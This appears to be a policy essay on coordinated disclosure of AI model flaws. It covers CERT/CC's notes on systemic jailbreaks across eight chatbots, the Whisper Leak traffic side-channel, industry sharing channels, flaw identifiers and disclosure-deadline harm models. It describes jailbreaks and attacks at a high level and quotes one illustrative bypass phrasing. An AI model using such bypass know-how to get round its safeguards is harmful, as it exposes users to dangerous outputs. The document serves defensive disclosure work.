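The hidden message that hijacked the email assistant may also work on assistants built with a rival's model, but forwarding the report up one supply chain won't reach the makers of those assistants. According to Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), many researchers who find a flaw in a general-purpose AI system report nothing or tell only one developer, because no infrastructure exists for passing the finding to everyone else.

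### Why separate products share a flaw

The simplest reason one flaw affects several developers is that they build on the same model. Retell AI, for example, sells businesses human-sounding voice agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. The coordinator CERT/CC warned in *Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency* (2025) that Retell's agents had too many permissions and too few guardrails, which attackers could exploit for mass phishing. Retell can cut those permissions itself. But a weakness in GPT-5's own safeguards would affect every company that builds on the model, and Retell could do little about it except add its own checks.

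Rival developers also make the same design choices. Many chatbots send an answer a few words at a time so that the user doesn't have to wait for the whole text, and a flaw in that method can affect companies that share no code or supplier.

It is harder to say why bypasses transfer, but one likely reason is that developers train on much the same public text and teach their models to refuse in similar ways. The two bypasses in CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) worked with almost identical wording on separately trained models. One affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and the other affected seven. CERT/CC considered each bypass minor on its own but thought the number of affected services raised the risk of an attack.

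### Whom to tell, and in what order

If one developer learns of a shared flaw before its rivals do, the rivals remain exposed and the developer gains a commercial advantage, because it can truthfully advertise a safer product while they are still working out what happened.

Telling every affected developer at once removes that head start but makes a leak more likely. If each recipient had an independent 2% chance of leaking the flaw (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be 20% with 11 recipients and 43% with 28. Each recipient also gets a method that probably works on its competitors' products. The reporter can slightly reduce the temptation to use it against them by sending each developer evidence from its own model only.

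A coordinator can take over finding contacts and keeping everyone to one disclosure date. According to its *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, CERT/CC offers help when several vendors may be affected, when the reporter gets no reply or doesn't know who is affected, and when the two sides disagree about whether a flaw exists or how serious it is. In a dispute, CERT/CC may be able to test the flaw independently. That would be especially useful for bypasses, which developers now mostly grade themselves.

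Private notice can't reach everyone who runs an open-weight model, but it doesn't always need to. If the flaw is in how a company serves the model, that company can fix it without the developer's help. If the flaw is in the weights, each company that hosts a copy needs a filter or a new version, and people running the model on their own machines will learn of the problem only from a public notice. CSET's *Securing AI* argues that machine learning disclosures, which now mainly inform vendors, should do more to inform users.

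CSET also wants disclosures to include more working attacks, because users of a machine-learning system often can't tell whether it is vulnerable without attacking it. This is reasonable for a malware detector but dangerous for a bypass that gives access to weapons advice. The reporter or a coordinator could instead share the working bypass privately with the largest hosts and publish only a warning.

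A reporter who wants to tell an open-weight developer about a flaw privately may publish it by accident. Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024) found in *Building Trust* that downloadable models had no common reporting method apart from the tools on Hugging Face, the main site that hosts them. Reporting a model there automatically opened a public discussion. As with ordinary software, asking for a private contact first is safer.

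### The Whisper Leak disclosure

In June 2025, two Microsoft researchers began warning AI companies that an eavesdropper could often work out what their users were talking about. Encryption hides the words of a conversation with a chatbot, but not the size and timing of the pieces in which the answer arrives. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained software to recognise one topic, the legality of money laundering, from those patterns alone. They then estimated how it would perform on a network carrying 10,000 other conversations for each one on that topic. For 17 of the 28 models they tested, it would pick out a fifth of the money-laundering conversations with no false alarms. A government could use the same technique to find people who ask about banned political topics.

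McDonald and Bar Or give only the month of each event, so the table shows the shortest and longest possible delays, assuming each company heard about the flaw in June.

| Month (2025) | Event | Days since notice |
|---|---|---|
| June | The researchers start notifying providers | 0 |
| August | OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI) repair the flaw | 32–91 |
| September | Mistral deploys its repair | 63–121 |
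| October | Microsoft deploys repairs across the models that it hosts | 93–152 |
| November | The researchers publish | 124–182 |

Other providers declined to act, for various reasons, and several never replied to repeated messages. McDonald and Bar Or don't name or count the companies in either group. Someone choosing a chatbot can therefore identify the four repaired services, but not which of the others refused.

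It is also unclear how many companies they notified. They report notifying 28 providers, but their results cover 28 models on the services of only 11 companies. The figure of 28 providers may be a mistake, or they may have contacted companies whose services they didn't test. For example, they thank Meta for its cooperation, and Meta isn't one of the 11. The four named repairs represent one provider in seven if the total was 28, or about a third of providers if it was close to 11.

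A single deadline would have suited some of these companies much better than others. Transluce's usual 60-day limit would have expired before Mistral or Microsoft finished, and Project Zero's 90-day limit before Microsoft did. The longer wait protected those companies' users, but not the users of companies that had refused or ignored the report, who remained exposed for months without knowing it. McDonald and Bar Or say they delayed publication to give willing vendors time, which seems the right basis for a common date, since a developer that doesn't answer has given no reason to wait.

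The researchers needed to publish the technical details for every service on the same date, because details about one would have helped attackers against the rest. But they could have published a general warning earlier. Other researchers had described a related attack in 2024, and the internet company Cloudflare had added random filler to its chatbots' answers that March to defend against it. OpenAI's similar defence was visible in its public code by 12 September 2025, when McDonald and Bar Or looked it up. A capable attacker could have learned a good deal from these sources before November.

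The flaw was also more serious in some models than in others. On Amazon's two models and two older versions of Google's Gemini, the same eavesdropper would have had more than 200 false alarms for every correct guess. A company with results like these could reasonably take longer to fix the flaw or decide that a fix wasn't worthwhile, although McDonald and Bar Or warn that attackers with more data would do better than they did.

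Microsoft employed both researchers, sold access to some of the affected models, and helped notify its competitors through its security response centre, so it could have given itself a head start. The dates suggest it gained nothing, since it finished after the other three companies named. Still, competitors would have had less reason to be suspicious if an outside coordinator had sent the notices.

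A company that hosts another developer's open-weight model can act on a flaw alone. The researchers found the leak in DeepSeek-R1 on both DeepSeek's service and Microsoft's, and Microsoft could protect its customers whatever DeepSeek decided.

### What coordinators can do now

CERT/CC's handling of the two shared bypasses is an example of coordination among competing companies. It told Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X, whose chatbot is Grok, on 8 April. It published on 25 April, which gave the first five companies 50 days' notice and X 17. CERT/CC lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but gives no notification date for Microsoft. Coordinators can also be late to learn who is affected, so even one that intends to notify every company at once may have to notify some later than others.

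CERT/CC reports that various vendors sent statements and changed their services to stop the bypasses. Yet its public note contains a statement only from DeepSeek and marks the other six notified companies as "unknown", so the public can't tell which services still had the bypasses on the day of publication. A coordinator can't compel a developer to repair a flaw or answer questions about it, but it can make sure the flaw is published even if the developer doesn't respond.

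A specialist AI security team at Carnegie Mellon University also helps CERT/CC. The team reviews reports sent through FLARE-AI and, when warranted, arranges disclosure with developers and the companies that build on their models.

Developers have their own arrangement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement that members signed in March 2025 to share information about flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into models, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. The Forum reports in its *Progress Update* that members have since exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. This lets a developer tell a rival's safety staff about a jailbreak quickly and without publicity.

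The Forum's channel doesn't reach every developer, however. Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, told a congressional subcommittee that the Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Those companies run five of the eight services affected by the first bypass in CERT/CC's note. The other three, DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok, belong to non-members. The sharing is also voluntary and between firms, so an outside researcher must rely on the first developer to pass the report on. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the channel heavily and publish how much they use it. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether a bypass reported to one member usually reaches the other five.

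### Identifiers for flaws that have no code base

A coordinator needs a name for each flaw so that everybody knows they are discussing the same one. For software, a CVE number does this by tying a vulnerability to a particular code base. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021) explores what would happen if flaws in machine learning got CVE numbers too. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) describes it as still unclear whether the CVE catalogue can capture AI flaws adequately.

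The two shared bypasses have no CVE number, only one from CERT/CC's own series, VU#667211. The machine-readable version of CERT/CC's note supports only two statuses, "affected" and "not affected", so it omits the six companies marked "unknown". The only company left is DeepSeek, which the record marks as not affected by the first bypass, although the text of the same record lists it among the affected services. DeepSeek had replied that the supposed leak of internal information was a hallucination and that it regarded the problem as a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability. It hadn't denied that the bypass worked. A security program that relied on this record would treat the flaw as involving only one company, whose product was safe.

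Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat explain why safety problems fit poorly in a system like this. A software vulnerability exists as soon as someone writes the faulty code, but a safety hazard may appear years after release because social expectations have changed. An answer that offends one group may also be acceptable to another, and a claim of bias has to meet a statistical standard.

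They propose using CVE numbers for AI security flaws and a parallel series, which they call Common Flaws and Exposures (CFE), for safety hazards. The plan draws heavily on earlier work by Cattell and colleagues. It would work as follows:

1. The developer publishes a model card, a document that states what the model is for and which known problems it won't try to fix.
2. The reporter sends the hazard to the developer and explains how the behaviour departs from the card.
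3. If the developer agrees, a neutral committee assigns a CFE number.
4. If the developer refuses, the reporter can go to a panel of adjudicators, which may ask the developer for data to support its refusal.
5. If the hazard stands, it goes into a public database, and the developer issues an advisory.

They also suggest a machine-readable format called Hazards Exposure eXchange (HEX), which a company could use to state whether a hazard affects its use of a model and why. For example, a company might be unaffected because it has guardrails in place, has trained the behaviour out, or never approved the model for that use. This would suit shared flaws much better than a yes-or-no record, since two companies using the same model may face very different risks.

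The weakest part of the plan is the model card. Sidhpurwala and colleagues give the example of a card that says a model has no protections and puts prompt injection out of scope, which would probably make a report of prompt injection invalid. Honest warnings are useful, but a developer could use the same rule to exclude any hazard it didn't want to fix. The panel might also be a weak check at first, because its initial members would come from the committee that issues the numbers. Cattell, in AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, describes the earlier process this plan draws on as untested, although a public red-teaming event has tried parts of it.

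### The clearinghouse proposal

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want one independent organisation to coordinate the disclosure of bypasses, as CERT/CC has long done for software flaws. It would accept reports all year from researchers and ordinary users whose identities it had checked. It would grade each bypass on a scale written with all the leading developers, and outside specialists would check whether the dangerous answers were accurate. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo that allowed reasonable time for repairs. When the embargo ended, it would help the researcher publish with credit and pay them a bounty funded by the developers. It would also release statistics on how often each model fails, how badly, and how long repairs take.

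The US government has built something similar for ordinary software. President Trump ordered a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities on 2 June 2026, and the White House (2026) announced its launch as Gold Eagle on 14 July. It uses advanced AI models to speed up the discovery and repair of software flaws, but it doesn't cover bypasses of the models themselves. In *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown points out that the announcement didn't specify who would take part, how long findings would stay inside the programme, whether participants could warn their customers, or whether anyone had promised to write or install patches. A researcher would want to know all of this before reporting a model bypass to a similar clearinghouse.

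A central collection of working bypasses would also attract thieves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that the organisation might securely host shared data for training developers' filters, so one break-in could expose attacks on many models. CERT/CC has accepted a comparable risk with unpatched software for decades. But a stolen software bug loses much of its value once users install the patch, whereas a small change may make an old bypass work again. The clearinghouse could keep each case's grade and dates permanently and delete the prompts after the repair. That would make the collection less dangerous, but developers would lose some of the training data they would most like to share.

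The proposal has developers paying for bounties but doesn't specify who would pay the staff and the specialists. If developers also paid them, the graders would depend on companies that prefer low grades. CERT/CC avoids that problem because CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, sponsors it, but this exposes it to changes in the federal budget. A fixed fee from each developer, set years in advance and unrelated to its results, would be a reasonable compromise.

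Competitors have shown that they can agree on grading. Anthropic drew up its scale for cyber bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft and Google after the US government intervened over Claude Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that other developers promise to join a shared scale if their rivals do, so that nobody has to go first. But the published statistics would make joining less attractive, because a developer that stayed out would avoid embarrassing numbers. The statistics could also mislead readers, because a popular model that thousands of people test will attract more reports than an obscure one with worse safeguards. It would be fairer to compare repair times or the results of trying the same bypass on every model.

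The clearinghouse would also have to decide whether to notify developers that its other members distrust. Telling a foreign rival about a bypass gives it a method to use against the other developers, but withholding the report leaves the rival's users exposed, and some of them may live in the same countries as the other developers' users.

Competition law also complicates sharing, because the members would be rivals exchanging information in private. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures, according to Mayer Brown (2025). A prompt that hijacks someone's email agent seems to fit that description, but one that gets a chatbot to explain a nerve agent fits less well, since nobody has broken into anything. The exemption is also unreliable. The law lapsed in September 2025, and CNAS (2026),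 a Washington think tank, criticizes Congress for relying on temporary extensions and failing to update the law for AI. The latest extension ran only to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026).

The Frontier Model Forum's experience suggests that the legal problems are manageable but slow to resolve. The Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on what they could share (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). It was still calling for clearer legal protections in 2026 (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). In its slides for a workshop at the US standards agency, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum also cautions against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a legal duty to report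 an incident. Notifying governments at the same time as developers could have that effect, and might make some developers reluctant to join.

Developers who exchange attack methods and repair advice probably run only a modest antitrust risk, because the exchange doesn't restrict what anyone sells. A joint decision to withdraw models or postpone releases until everyone had made repairs would be much riskier. The clearinghouse could set the date for publishing a bypass and let each developer decide alone what to do with its product.

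## Setting the disclosure window

A clearinghouse would have to choose a publication date for each bypass, just as a researcher who reports to a single developer does. Both could copy deadlines from software security, but those are changing fast. Google's Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter deadlines in November 2026, while OpenAI chose in 2025 to have no fixed deadline.

### Current windows for software bugs

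All three policies cover bugs that the companies report in other people's software, not flaws that outsiders report in the companies' own models. A researcher who sends Anthropic a way around Claude's safeguards therefore can't hold Anthropic to the windows below. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* leaves such reports to a separate policy.

| Policy | Standard window | If attackers already use the bug | Wait between a patch and full details | Extra time |
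|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | 7 days | None | Rare exceptions, such as for hardware |
| Anthropic, for bugs reported from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | 7 days | Usually 30 days | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress, or 7 if attackers already use the bug |
| OpenAI, announced June 2025 | Open-ended | The announcement gives none | The announcement gives none | Not needed, but OpenAI may publish in the public interest |

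Under its new "Full X" policy, Project Zero will publish a bug's details X days after reporting it, regardless of when or whether the vendor fixes it, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Under the old 90+30 policy, if a vendor released a patch on day 25, Project Zero waited until day 55 to publish the details, which gave users a month to install the patch. From January 2028, it will publish them on day 30. Anthropic is keeping the month's wait after a patch, so it would generally hold the full details of the same bug until day 55.

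The first fix for the Dolby audio bug arrived 84 days after Project Zero reported it. A 30-day deadline would have published the details 54 days before that fix and left Pixel owners exposed to a published flaw for 163 days instead of 82. Project Zero is betting that Dolby and the phone makers would have moved faster under that deadline.

According to *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), some high- and critical-severity reports have passed Anthropic's existing 90-day limit without publication. Anthropic is giving the maintainers 30 more days on these reports. That is considerate, but maintainers who have seen one deadline pass without publication may not take the next one seriously.

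### Why Google and Anthropic want shorter windows

Both companies argue that bugs don't stay secret for as long as they used to. If one AI model can find a bug, someone running another model is increasingly likely to find it too. Anthropic reports that the rate of rediscovery is rising but gives no figure. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that the company's bounty programme now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. This is a count and not a rate, so some of the rise may only mean that people send more reports. Still, if honest researchers keep finding the same bugs, criminals probably find them too.

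For a related reason, Project Zero no longer waits an extra month after a patch before publishing its write-up. Attackers can learn from a patch where the bug was, and language models have cut the time it takes to turn that knowledge into an attack. Project Zero now treats this time as zero, which it admits is an imperfect model of attackers' behaviour. On that assumption, holding back the write-up for another month protects nobody and may mislead users into thinking that the bug is still secret.

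Its last reason is workload, since Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year. Under the old rules, each one could start a negotiation over whether the vendor had really fixed the bug and whether it deserved a grace period. The disclosure date no longer depends on either question, though Project Zero will still record whether a fix exists and say so if it doesn't.

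OpenAI expected a similar flood of bugs but drew the opposite conclusion: it leaves the timing of disclosure open by default and describes this stance as developer-friendly. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) justifies this because OpenAI's models are predicted to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which may take longer to fix well. Both arguments can be sound. A flood of bugs gives each maintainer more to do, which favours longer windows, but it also makes each bug harder to keep secret, which favours shorter ones.

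### The maintainers' objections

Before setting its schedule, Project Zero consulted the vendors to which it reports the most bugs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, their main worry was that a sudden change would give attackers unfixed bugs to exploit, so Project Zero staged the change over more than a year. Staging does less to address two other problems the vendors raised. They warned that they might have to fix bugs reported by Project Zero before more dangerous ones from researchers who set no deadline, and that some companies might stop trying altogether.

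Volunteers may feel the pressure most. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts maintainers will burn out and give up, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 100,000 new vulnerabilities in 2026, thinks security teams are well past being able to simply patch faster.

Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replies that in 2026, volunteer projects fixed every bug her team sent them in under 30 days, except one that took 31. But these maintainers had a 90-day deadline and a manageable number of well-written reports. According to Anthropic's public dashboard, by 2 November 2026 the company had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for only 629, or 12%. Many of the reports may have been recent, and some projects may have fixed bugs without telling Anthropic,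 so these figures don't give a failure rate. They do suggest that Project Zero's success with volunteers might not continue if the volume of reports were much larger.

Anthropic tries to limit the burden on a project by agreeing on a pace before sending it many reports, and includes a possible patch where it can. Someone who reports a model flaw can rarely supply a patch, because only the developer can retrain the model or change its filters. The reporter can at least avoid sending each variant of a bypass as a separate urgent report.

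### Evidence that deadlines speed repair

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus to estimate how publishing a vulnerability affects patching. They found that if a vendor hasn't yet released a patch, its chance of doing so at any given moment rises nearly two and a half times once the vulnerability is public. Vendors also responded faster to severe vulnerabilities and more slowly to those that CERT/CC had not published. This last result suggests that an unknown researcher with a jailbreak may have to bring in a coordinator to exert the same pressure.

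This is the best direct evidence available, but it is old and open to dispute. Shape of Code (2016), a blog, used data released by Arora and colleagues to plot how long vulnerabilities from 2001 to 2003 went unpatched, and questioned the popular belief that publicity hurries vendors. A simple plot can mislead, because researchers may publish when a vendor is already slow. Vulnerabilities were not randomly assigned to publication, and a statistical model can adjust for differences of this kind only if they were recorded.

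Arora and colleagues also measured the effect of publication itself, whereas a deadline works mainly through the threat of publication. The main evidence for the effect of that threat is Project Zero's own record. Project Zero saw one vendor respond 40% faster over seven years of reports about the same product, and another double the frequency of its security updates. But Project Zero chose which vendors to mention, and vendors had other reasons to improve over those years.

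The grace period gives better evidence that vendors work to the date they are given. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 bugs within 90 days and another 238 in the next 14 days. Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a patch. If it had refused every grace period and vendors had worked no faster, it would have published 298 unpatched bugs, or 15% instead of 3%. Vendors might well have finished many of the 238 sooner if they had known no extension was coming. Project Zero has now abolished the grace period, so it will soon learn whether vendors fix bugs faster without one.

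A rule change in 2020 had less effect. Project Zero began publishing at 90 days even when a vendor had patched early, hoping that vendors would patch sooner to give their users time to update. It saw no significant change in how fast they developed patches, according to The Verge's *Google Project Zero will give a 30-day grace period*, and it dropped the rule the next year. Full 90 is close to that failed rule, so there is little reason to expect much from removing the extra month. If shorter deadlines work this time, the likely cause is the cut from 90 days to 30.

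### When waiting reduces harm

A simple model helps to show what these arguments depend on. Suppose that a flaw does *a* units of harm per day while it is private and *b* units per day once it is public but unrepaired. The developer repairs it on day *F*, and the reporter publishes on day *w*. If publication comes no later than the repair, total harm is

*aw* + *b*(*F* − *w*)

Each day of waiting adds *a* to the total and subtracts *b*. With *F* fixed, waiting helps only if *b* exceeds *a*. The total changes by the same amount each day, so the best date is either the first day or the day of the repair.

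A longer window may also let the developer put off the repair. Write *F*′ for the number of days by which the repair slips when the window grows by one day. One more day of privacy still adds *a*, but it now shortens the public, unrepaired period by only 1 − *F*′ days. Waiting one more day helps only if

*b*(1 − *F*′) > *a*

The numbers in the following two cases are invented for illustration. In the first, attackers would copy a bypass if it were published. In the second, users would avoid a biased product if they knew about the bias.

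| Illustrative case | *a* | *b* | *F* | Harm if published at once | Harm if published on day 60 | Harm if published at repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard bypass | 1 | 10 | 20 | 200 | Already repaired | 20 |
| Biased product | 10 | 6 | 180 | 1,080 | 1,320 | 1,800 |

For the bypass, waiting avoids nine-tenths of the harm and remains the better choice unless each extra day of the window delays the repair by at least 0.9 days. For the biased product, a standard 60-day window causes 240 more units of harm than immediate publication, and waiting for the repair causes 720 more. These figures assume that keeping the report private does not speed up the repair. If the company could show that it would repair the product in 100 days privately but take 180 under public pressure, waiting privately would cause 1,000 units of harm, slightly less than immediate publication. A reporter should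 ask for good evidence before accepting such a claim.

The result of Arora and colleagues gives a rough test for cases between these two. If a developer has the same chance of finishing the repair each day, multiplying that chance by 2.5 cuts the average wait to 40% of what it was. Publishing at once then does 0.4*bF* units of harm on average, compared with *aF* for staying private until the repair, so publishing does less harm if *b* is less than 2.5 times *a*. For the bypass, where *b* is ten times *a*, publishing would do 80 units of harm, compared with 20 for staying private, so the reporter should still wait.

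Deadlines make the most sense if developers tend to use all the time they get. Suppose the bypass takes at least 20 days to repair, and the developer finishes on the deadline if it allows that long. The next table shows the total harm for three deadlines, with *a* = 1 and with *a* = 5. The higher value might apply if attackers were finding the bypass for themselves.

| Deadline | Harm if rediscovery is rare (*a* = 1) | Harm if rediscovery is common (*a* = 5) |
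|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 110 | 150 |
| 20 days | 20 | 100 |
| 90 days | 90 | 450 |

The best deadline in both columns is the shortest one that the developer can meet. When rediscovery is rare, a 10-day deadline does slightly more harm than a 90-day one, so a cautious reporter should err toward allowing more time. When rediscovery is common, the 90-day deadline does three times as much harm as the 10-day one. Project Zero made essentially this argument for changing its policy, and vendors reply that 30 days may be less than they need.

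Anthropic gives serious bugs a shorter window, while Project Zero doesn't let severity affect the date, on the grounds that severity doesn't change how likely attackers are to find a bug. In the model, if a flaw is ten times as severe, *a* and *b* both rise tenfold and the best date stays the same, which supports Project Zero. But a developer can often repair a severe flaw sooner by taking staff off other work, so Anthropic's shorter window makes sense if it prompts developers to do that.

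Real values of *a* and *b* are hard to find. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied large technology firms that received early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model good at finding bugs. Before they had it, attackers exploited only 1.4% of the firms' published vulnerabilities within a month of publication. That share then fell by about two-thirds relative to Chinese firms without access, mainly because attackers were already exploiting fewer of the bugs at publication. The firms also published more than twice as many bugs and repaired them as fast as before. This suggests that large companies with better tools can keep up, though it doesn't show that volunteers can.

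Most software bugs, then, are not attacked within a month of publication, but publication can be very dangerous for the few that attackers exploit. Mosk cites earlier work that found attacks on a vulnerability rose by several orders of magnitude after it was published. Project Zero, by contrast, sees no substantial difference in attacks between the bugs it publishes unfixed and those it publishes after a patch, partly because a patch usually follows soon after a missed deadline. A universal bypass is closer to the few dangerous bugs, because anyone can paste in a working prompt.

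### What the model leaves out

In the model, harm ends once the flaw is repaired. This is wrong for ordinary software, because users stay exposed until they install the patch. It is more accurate for a chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers, where a new filter can protect every user the same day. The developer of a hosted chatbot therefore has a weak case for delaying disclosure by an extra month after the repair, unless the same bypass still works on a rival's model or on downloaded copies.

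Repairing a hosted model also reveals less than patching downloadable software. Attackers can download a patch and study it, but they can only probe a filter on the developer's servers by sending it prompts and watching what it blocks. Secrecy after the repair is therefore probably more useful for such a filter than for a PDF reader.

The harm rates also change over time, and nobody knows *F* in advance. Attacks may surge after publication and then fade as defenders learn to spot them. A private flaw may become more dangerous as other people discover it. Given this uncertainty, a fixed date is often sensible because it limits the loss if the developer's estimate is wrong, even though the best date under the simple formula never falls between the first day and the day of the repair.

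A short deadline can also reduce the quality of the fix. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, a 2008 paper that models how a public planner would choose the deadline, notes that the protected period affects how good the patch is as well as how soon it arrives. A filter written in a hurry might block the reported prompt but miss similar ones, or start refusing harmless questions. The developer may also neglect a worse flaw to meet the deadline, a harm the paper's model doesn't include.

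Finally, adding up units of harm doesn't account for who suffers it. Rejected applicants may have a right to know why a hiring model marked them down, even if publication doesn't speed the repair, and they may need to know while they can still complain. The formula also omits the long-term benefits of publication. Project Zero, for example, publishes technical details partly so that other researchers can use them to prevent whole classes of bugs.

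### A procedure for AI flaws

**The reporter should set a default publication date in the first message.** If an attacker could use the flaw, 60 days is a reasonable start, as in Transluce's policy. That is longer than Anthropic's window for serious software bugs, but changes to a model can be slow, and some companies named in the Whisper Leak case needed more than 60 days even for a repair on their own servers. A reporter could ask for 30 days if a simple filter or a change of permissions would block the attack. If no attacker is involved and people could protect themselves by avoiding the product, the reporter should publish once the evidence is solid, perhaps after giving the developer a week to correct errors in the report. A reporter who relies on a developer's safe harbor should first check whether its terms allow reporters to set a date.

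The disclosure date should be counted from the day of the report, as under Full X, and should not change when the developer announces a repair. Project Zero often had to negotiate with vendors over whether a bug counted as fixed. That disagreement would be worse for a bypass whose success rate has fallen from 28% to 3%. With a fixed date, the reporter can publish the lower rate and let readers judge it. The reporter should still consider whether the method works when deciding what to publish.

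Anthropic will aim to bring in a coordinator after 15 days of silence from a maintainer, which is a sensible rule for AI flaws too. In a 60-day window, this leaves the coordinator 45 days to find someone who will read the report.

**The window should be extended only for a reason that an outsider could check.** Project Zero used to grant 14 extra days to a vendor that committed to releasing a patch in that time, and Anthropic still allows 14 days to a maintainer who is engaged and making progress. Some repairs need much longer. Google extended the deadline for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws, to 216 days, but it made only ten such exceptions in 2,103 cases. Comparable reasons for an AI flaw include a retraining run with a finish date, several developers who need to act together, or a hospital that can't replace a model immediately. "We are still looking into it" isn't enough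 by itself. The reporter should write down the new date and the reason, so that a developer who asks for a second extension has to explain what went wrong during the first.

**Earlier publication makes sense if keeping the flaw private no longer protects people, as when the method is already circulating.** If attackers are using the flaw, the seven-day rule for software is a good model for warning the public, though the warning can leave out a prompt that is less widely known among attackers. Publishing early also makes sense if the developer asks for it, or if new evidence shows that the flaw is hurting users who could avoid it if they knew about it.

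**A reporter can publish the warning before the method.** In July 2025, Project Zero announced that it would name the vendor, product, report date and deadline within about a week of each report, while keeping the details private (Willis, 2025). It reasons that attackers gain little from learning that somebody has found a bug in a large product, since all large products have bugs. The same holds for news that a leading chatbot has another universal bypass. More detail is riskier for AI than for software, though, because a single sentence such as "The trick is to ask in the form of a legal contract" may be the whole attack.

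| Stage | What to publish | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| After every affected developer has the report | Developer, product, general kind of harm, report date and deadline | Anything that hints at the method |
| Deadline, with the flaw unrepaired | Versions tested, failure rate, the developer's reply and ways to reduce the danger | Working prompts and dangerous answers |
| After a repair | Dates, the old and new failure rates, and the method if it no longer works on other models | Dangerous answers, and prompts that could revive the attack |

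An early warning may do less harm than either complete privacy or full publication. Suppose news of the bypass makes attackers search a little harder, raising harm from 1 to 1.2 units per day, but the publicity shortens the repair from 20 days to 15. Total harm would be 18 units, against 20 under complete privacy and 200 under full publication. These numbers are invented too, and if the publicity saved only three days, the warning would do slightly more harm than complete privacy. For a biased product, the warning provides nearly all the benefit, and little needs to be withheld except applicants' personal data.

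**If the developer refuses to repair the flaw, the reporter can publish the refusal.** When a vendor tells Project Zero that it won't issue a patch, the team publishes the technical details and its assessment of the vendor's reply, then treats the flaw as an ordinary bug. It finds that vendors now examine its reports more carefully. Publishing the details works badly for a bypass that yields weapons advice, because the developer's refusal doesn't make the method any safer. In that case, the reporter can publish the existence of the bypass, its failure rate and the developer's answer, and give the method privately to a coordinator or a government body that can test it.

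**When nobody can repair a flaw, the developer may still be able to protect users by changing something else.** Software vendors have begun to protect users without a patch, for instance by temporarily disabling the affected code. An AI developer might remove a tool from an agent, restrict a feature to identified customers or withdraw the product. The reporter should give the developer time to make such a change, which may take only days.

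If the flaw remains, *F* has no end, and a deadline for publishing the full details serves no purpose. If publication would do more harm than secrecy, the reporter should warn the public that the weakness exists, withhold the method and set a date to reconsider, say in six months. By then another researcher may have published the method, or the developer may have replaced the model. If secrecy would do more harm, each day of waiting adds to that harm, so the reporter should publish everything that helps people avoid the product.

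## Triage, repair and checking the repair

In a 60-day window, the developer's staff have to acknowledge the report, reproduce the flaw, grade its severity, find the team that can change the system, reduce the harm, retest and reply. The wait can feel long to a reporter who sent all the evidence on the first day, but the quickest change may stop little more than the reported example.

### Preparing to receive reports

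In *From bugs to bypasses*, a joint post from September 2025, the NCSC and AISI advised developers on handling reported bypasses. According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, their main condition is that a developer first has mature security management and disclosure procedures, because its staff may otherwise mishandle the reports. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the agencies also want a clear scope, so that participants know what counts as success. Developers should review their own systems and deal with the weaknesses they find before launch. Each report should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through a unique ID and tools for copying and sharing conversations.

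Dealing with known weaknesses first saves staff from reading many reports about them. The agencies warn that sorting reports could still take a lot of work, and that opening a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer.

A trial at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024 gives some idea of the workload. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants submitted 200 reports in two days about OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The organisers had three months to prepare and used four pieces of software. They ended up running a help desk in the room and doubt that the event would have worked without it.

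### From receipt to reply

No standard sets a time for each step. The suggestions below cover urgent and ordinary flaws. A flaw is urgent if attackers are already using it or if it could contribute to mass harm. An ordinary flaw has a 60-day window.

| Step | What staff should produce | Urgent flaw | Ordinary flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | A case number and a person to contact | Same day | Day 3 |
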